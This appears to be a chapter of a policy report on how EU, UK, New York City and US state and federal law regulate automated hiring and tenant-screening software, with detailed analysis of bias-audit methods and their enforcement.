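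On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated, and handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

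In the earlier tenant score example, the applicant scored 510 against a minimum of 550 because of an unpaid store card and a late car loan. The company could tell her that she would have passed without either one. She could then check both entries and contest any errors, and the company would not have to reveal its weights. If it also told her which data it had used, she would learn that her housing subsidy and years of on-time rent payments had not affected her score. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act would not entitle her to this explanation.

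A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides what the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that national law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austrian law did, because those interests must be weighed in each case.

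The ruling is useful beyond lending because it concerned a €10 phone plan, and losing a flat or a job is usually more serious. But CK waited more than five years after winning in Austria to learn what she was entitled to. The right to this explanation also applies only to automated decisions, so an employer that can show a recruiter really considered the application doesn't owe it.

### What the AI Act requires of hiring software

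The EU's AI Act depends much less on who made the decision. It classifies AI systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and its list of high-risk purposes includes recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the list. The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding, but their examples closely match the products in the American cases.

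Software that compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking or a label such as "high fit" or "low fit" is high-risk even if recruiters can override it. Software that searches databases for candidates, like Workday's Fetch, is also high-risk, as is software that gives applicants a risk score after a background check. The European Commission notes that an employer might exclude people flagged as "high risk" before anyone reviews their files.

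A vendor can claim an exemption for software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as scheduling interviews or confirming that a lawyer is on the official register, but the vendor must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption isn't available to software that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, so match scores will rarely qualify.

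The vendor of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine the training data for possible bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For hiring software, the vendor checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the software.

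The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right can apply even when a person made the decision with the system's help, so it could cover some applicants who get no explanation under Article 22.

These rules apply only to AI. A fixed limit that people wrote themselves, like iTutorGroup's alleged age cutoffs, does not count as AI under the Act, although other laws prohibit age discrimination. None of the duties for high-risk hiring software has taken effect yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

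Private employers may be able to avoid the duties for longer. A vendor that lawfully puts a system on the EU market before that date can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, it could sell a match score to one employer in November 2027 and to hundreds more afterwards. But vendors often update their models, and replacing the model that produces the scores could well count as a significant change. The exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

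The European Union's July amendments also allow companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This could help with a problem that has held back audits in the United States, where vendors and employers often lack the personal details needed to compare groups.

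### Which tenant screening the AI Act covers

The high-risk list is exhaustive and has no separate category for tenant screening, but some tenant screening falls under other entries. For example, software that public authorities use to assess or prioritise applicants for social housing is high-risk because the list includes essential public benefits and services.

The list also covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. The European Commission interprets creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay for credit or services, and says a credit score intended to determine access to housing is high-risk. This applies even if one company calculates the score and another uses it. An AI score that predicts missed rent should therefore be covered, even if the vendor calls it a tenant score.

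A private landlord's criminal record check would not count as a credit score, and CrimSAFE's fixed rules might not count as AI. Software that mainly looks for forged payslips falls under an exception for detecting financial fraud. A score that predicts only whether tenants will damage the flat is probably outside the Act's list, since it doesn't predict payment. The Act therefore covers hiring software much more fully than tenant screening.

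### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. UK employers, unlike those in the EU, generally don't need one of the three exceptions to automate rejections, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

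The British rules apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In judging this, an employer must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, which makes it harder to count someone who only clicks a button as meaningful involvement. The UK regulator, the ICO, already takes a strict view in recruitment, as with the red-labelled applicants whom managers rejected after a glance.

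A German court might also treat that red label as decisive, but the German employer may have broken the law just by automating the rejection, while the British one has broken it only if it failed to provide the safeguards. British employers therefore have more freedom to use software that may choose better than their recruiters, but more of the burden falls on rejected applicants, who have to ask for a review.

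The UK Act also doesn't say whether a vendor's score can be a decision in its own right. SCHUFA came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. If they don't follow it, only the employer would owe the applicant an explanation, and the employer might not know how the vendor calculated the score.

Because the ICO doesn't count the result of a knock-out rule as a decision, an applicant who ticks the wrong box may have no right to a review. Applicants who do have the right may never hear of it if the employer wrongly believes a person makes its decisions.

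## New York City's bias-audit law and the rules that followed

New York City was the first place in the world to make employers audit their hiring software for bias and publish the results. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law was meant to help applicants avoid employers with unfair software, which would push employers to buy something better. Few employers have published an audit, partly because each decides for itself whether the law applies. Several states have since written their own rules, while the federal government has turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind the audits.

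### What employers must do

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have developed or used the tool and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it started using the tool. Audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. They don't cover age, so they can't be used to test the age-discrimination claim against Workday.

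Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. A notice on the employer's careers page is enough, so many applicants may never see it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool all year could in theory owe $547,500, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

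### How an employer can rule itself out

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its rules. A score counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. A computer must also have identified at least some of the inputs or set their weights. This requirement excludes most knock-out rules, such as the age limits alleged at iTutorGroup.

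If an employer chooses interviewees based 40% on a match score, 30% on work experience and 30% on a writing sample, the law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it no longer needs an audit unless the score can overrule the other criteria. The software is the same, and an applicant with a low score may be no better off. Few employers are likely to have written down such weights, so the rule is hard to check.

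The advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology objected in its *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that the city's draft definition was narrower than the one in the law. The research institute Data & Society made the same complaint in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. They were right that the draft narrowed the law, because an employer can say that its recruiters always keep their discretion, and nobody outside the company can see how they use it.

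The recruiter who opens the top 25 of 500 ranked applications considers nothing about the other 475 applicants except their rank, which looks like relying on the ranking alone. But the employer can truthfully say that she weighed many factors in choosing among the 25. The rules don't explain whether to judge the tool by the applicants whose applications she read or by those she never reached.

### Why the median hides a gap at the top

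If the software selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each demographic group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each demographic group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

The city's rules illustrate the second method with a tool that scores "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 25% ÷ 75%, or 0.33. An audit may contain so little data that a few scores change the ratio substantially. In this example, two more high scores among the Asian women would have raised it to 0.56.

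A bigger problem is that employers seldom interview as many as half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average of group A is 0.2 standard deviations above that of group B. This gap is small enough that a random member of group B would outscore a random member of group A about 44% of the time.

If the average score is +0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, the combined median is 0. The share above it is 54.0% in group A and 46.0% in group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. For the top 2.5% of all applicants, the cutoff is about 1.97, and the shares above it are 3.07% and 1.92%, which gives a ratio of only 0.63. The table shows how the ratio falls as the employer becomes more selective.

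| Applicants who count as selected | Group A, per 10,000 | Group B, per 10,000 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% (the city's method) | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| Top 25% | 2,816 | 2,183 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 1,174 | 826 | 0.70 |
| Top 2.5% | 307 | 192 | 0.63 |

The same scores satisfy the four-fifths rule when the cutoff is the median but fail it at every other cutoff in the table. With 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who opened the top 25 files would see about 15 people from group A and 10 from group B, although the impact ratio in the published audit was 0.85.

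The median has advantages. A vendor's customers use different cutoffs, so the city needed a measure that works for all of them. A comparison at the median also uses everybody's score, whereas a split of 15 to 10 could easily occur by chance. But an auditor with data from many employers could report the ratio at several cutoffs. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median unrealistic and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

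### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and her co-authors spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The 53% figure needs careful reading because a fair tool could produce a low ratio by chance. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, one for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic groups, and each combination of the two. Some of those groups are tiny, and the audit compares every group with the one that did best. *Null Compliance* counted individual ratios in an earlier, smaller set of reports and found only nine of 386 below 0.8.

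In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and this missing data could change the results in either direction. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 120, and the ratio would be 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed this kind of worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%.

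An employer's posted audit may also reveal little about that employer. The rules let employers pool their data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue software that seemed to draw on the same analysis. Pooling can hide disparities. Bommasani and colleagues found that it did at pymetrics, whose own researchers had published only combined figures. Federal guidelines, by contrast, call for measuring adverse impact separately for each job.

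If there aren't enough real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data. About 16% of the reports relied on it. In one of the worst cases Gerchick and her co-authors found, the auditor had invented applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are about the same on average for every group, so an audit of them can't detect bias in the actual software.

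### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined jobseeker might. With later checks and an email survey of the employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

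The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, whereas the students did not apply. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of cleaners or warehouse workers. Above all, an employer could have decided that its software fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where the absence of an audit can't show whether an employer is breaking the law.

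Some employers avoided the duty by giving up the software. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had avoided the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This helped applicants only if those employers' recruiters chose more fairly than the software would have.

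Employers also have a good reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for hiding a bad result is uncertain and probably small, while publishing it could help someone bring a discrimination case. The published results are therefore likely to be better than those for all the software employers use.

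### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had tested the city's 311 telephone line with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

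The city received only two complaints in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city's department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using, so the low number of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are complying.

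The department had also examined 32 companies and, according to the blog post, found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving such things as audit quality and auditor independence. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published an audit. The comparison therefore doesn't cover employers that had published none, where the more serious violations are likely to be. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

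The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits every year and get technical help from another city agency. Citing limited resources, it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals weaken the rest of the plan, because handling complaints better has little effect when the department receives so few.

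A separate city law, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, requires a study of how these tools and other algorithms affect employees. It doesn't change the definition that lets employers decide the bias-audit law doesn't apply to them.

### What the states have added

The main state rules on hiring software rely less on audits and more on discrimination law, notices and the right to a review.

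| State | Main addition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discrimination rules cover software that only assists a person; employers must keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois | Ban on discriminatory use of AI, and a duty to notify applicants | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using software is no defence to a discrimination claim | In force since October 2026; notices start in October 2027 |
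| Colorado | Correction of errors and some human review, for jobs and housing | Due in January 2027 |

California's Civil Rights Council avoided much of the loophole in New York City's law by covering any automated system that helps a person make an employment decision, so an employer can't avoid the rules by pointing to the recruiter's discretion. The regulations also state that a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can be the employer's agent, which is the theory Derek Mobley is using against Workday. The four-year retention rule should preserve the scores and other records that plaintiffs need, although they may still have to fight for access.

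In Illinois, amendments to the Human Rights Act in force since January 2026 require employers to tell applicants when they use AI and prohibit using it to discriminate, according to the pro-business legal group Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intent, and employers may not use postcodes as a substitute for a protected trait. By contrast, Texas's AI law, which took effect the same month, bans intentional discrimination but says that a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent.

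Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Under the part already in force, the use of screening software "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint, as the audit firm BABL AI quotes it. An employer can't blame the vendor's score for a biased result. From October 2027, employers must also tell applicants if software is a "substantial factor" in a decision. According to Ogletree Deakins, only the state attorney general can enforce that duty, but applicants can still bring ordinary discrimination claims.

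Connecticut does not require an audit, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested for bias, as Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* explains. California has a similar provision. An employer that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to reveal them, so companies have some reason not to do as Workday did and keep every test secret under attorney-client privilege.

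### Colorado's shrinking law, and the gap in housing

In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious state law but never enforced it. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI and to assess the AI's impact every year. Many in the technology industry warned that this burden would make companies avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

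On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act that drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies will have to disclose when software "materially influence[s]" an important decision. People who get an unfavourable decision will be able to correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, criticises the law's many exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue.

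The replacement also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the software, according to Holland & Knight (2026). For example, a vendor could not use such a clause to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

Colorado goes furthest beyond New York City and Connecticut on housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* covers housing decisions, and its definition of the technology includes scores, rankings and recommendations. A tenant rejected over someone else's eviction record could correct the record and might also get the landlord to reconsider, a step the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't require.

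California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions about both jobs and housing, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human reviewer counts only if they understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result, so a leasing agent who sees only the word "decline" would not count. Under New York City's rules, an employer could argue that a similarly uninformed recruiter had used her discretion.

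### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority in enforcement. He also directed the attorney general to start repealing regulations based on disparate impact and to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use it. The EEOC had already removed its 2023 guidance on hiring software from its website in January. The guidance had warned employers that they could be liable for a tool's disparate impact even if a vendor had designed it.

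The federal housing department, HUD, made similar changes. In 2025 it withdrew guidance issued a year earlier on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening. In January 2026 it proposed to delete its disparate impact rule, which sets out the three-stage test for such claims.

Agencies can't abolish disparate-impact claims by themselves. Congress wrote them into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, so applicants and tenants can still sue. New York City's audits don't depend on federal policy either, because the city wrote the impact ratio into its own rules.

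Applicants have lost the EEOC as an investigator. The agency can demand an employer's records before it files a lawsuit, whereas private plaintiffs, like those suing Workday, have to fight for them after filing.

The Justice Department objects that disparate-impact liability pressures employers into racial discrimination, and audits do carry that risk. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.7 could add points to the lower-scoring group's scores, which would be disparate treatment. It could instead look for the cause. If the software deducts points for an employment gap that has no bearing on the job, removing that feature helps everyone who has a gap, whatever their race or sex.

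### Are the audits worth having?

The best argument for mandatory audits is that without them, outsiders see almost nothing of how screening software treats applicants. Mandatory audits use real applicants, so they can detect disparities that name-swap audits miss. They also don't depend on a rejected applicant finding a lawyer. Even New York's poor audits have let researchers identify specific faults, such as missing data and the use of the median, that legislators elsewhere can correct.

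Employers object to the cost and to rules that differ from place to place. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, complains in *Connecticut’s New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice* of an "increasingly inconsistent state-level patchwork". A company that hires nationally may need an audit for New York City, a notice for Illinois and a review process for Colorado. This burden is heaviest for small employers, who may need the software least. Sharing a vendor's audit is cheaper, but it produces pooled figures from which an applicant can learn little.

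An impact ratio, like a name-swap audit, doesn't measure how well the software chooses, and a low ratio may reflect real differences in qualifications. In trials, some tools picked better candidates than recruiters did. If employers abandon such a tool because of a low ratio, both they and their applicants are worse off.

The most serious objection is that an audit can make biased software look safe and so mislead applicants. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

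These are reasons to change the audits rather than abandon them. Gerchick and her co-authors recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place. That would make missing and outdated audits easy to spot, but only among employers that admit the law covers them. The city would also have to apply the law to any score or ranking that determines which applications a recruiter opens, however much discretion she has over the ones she reads.
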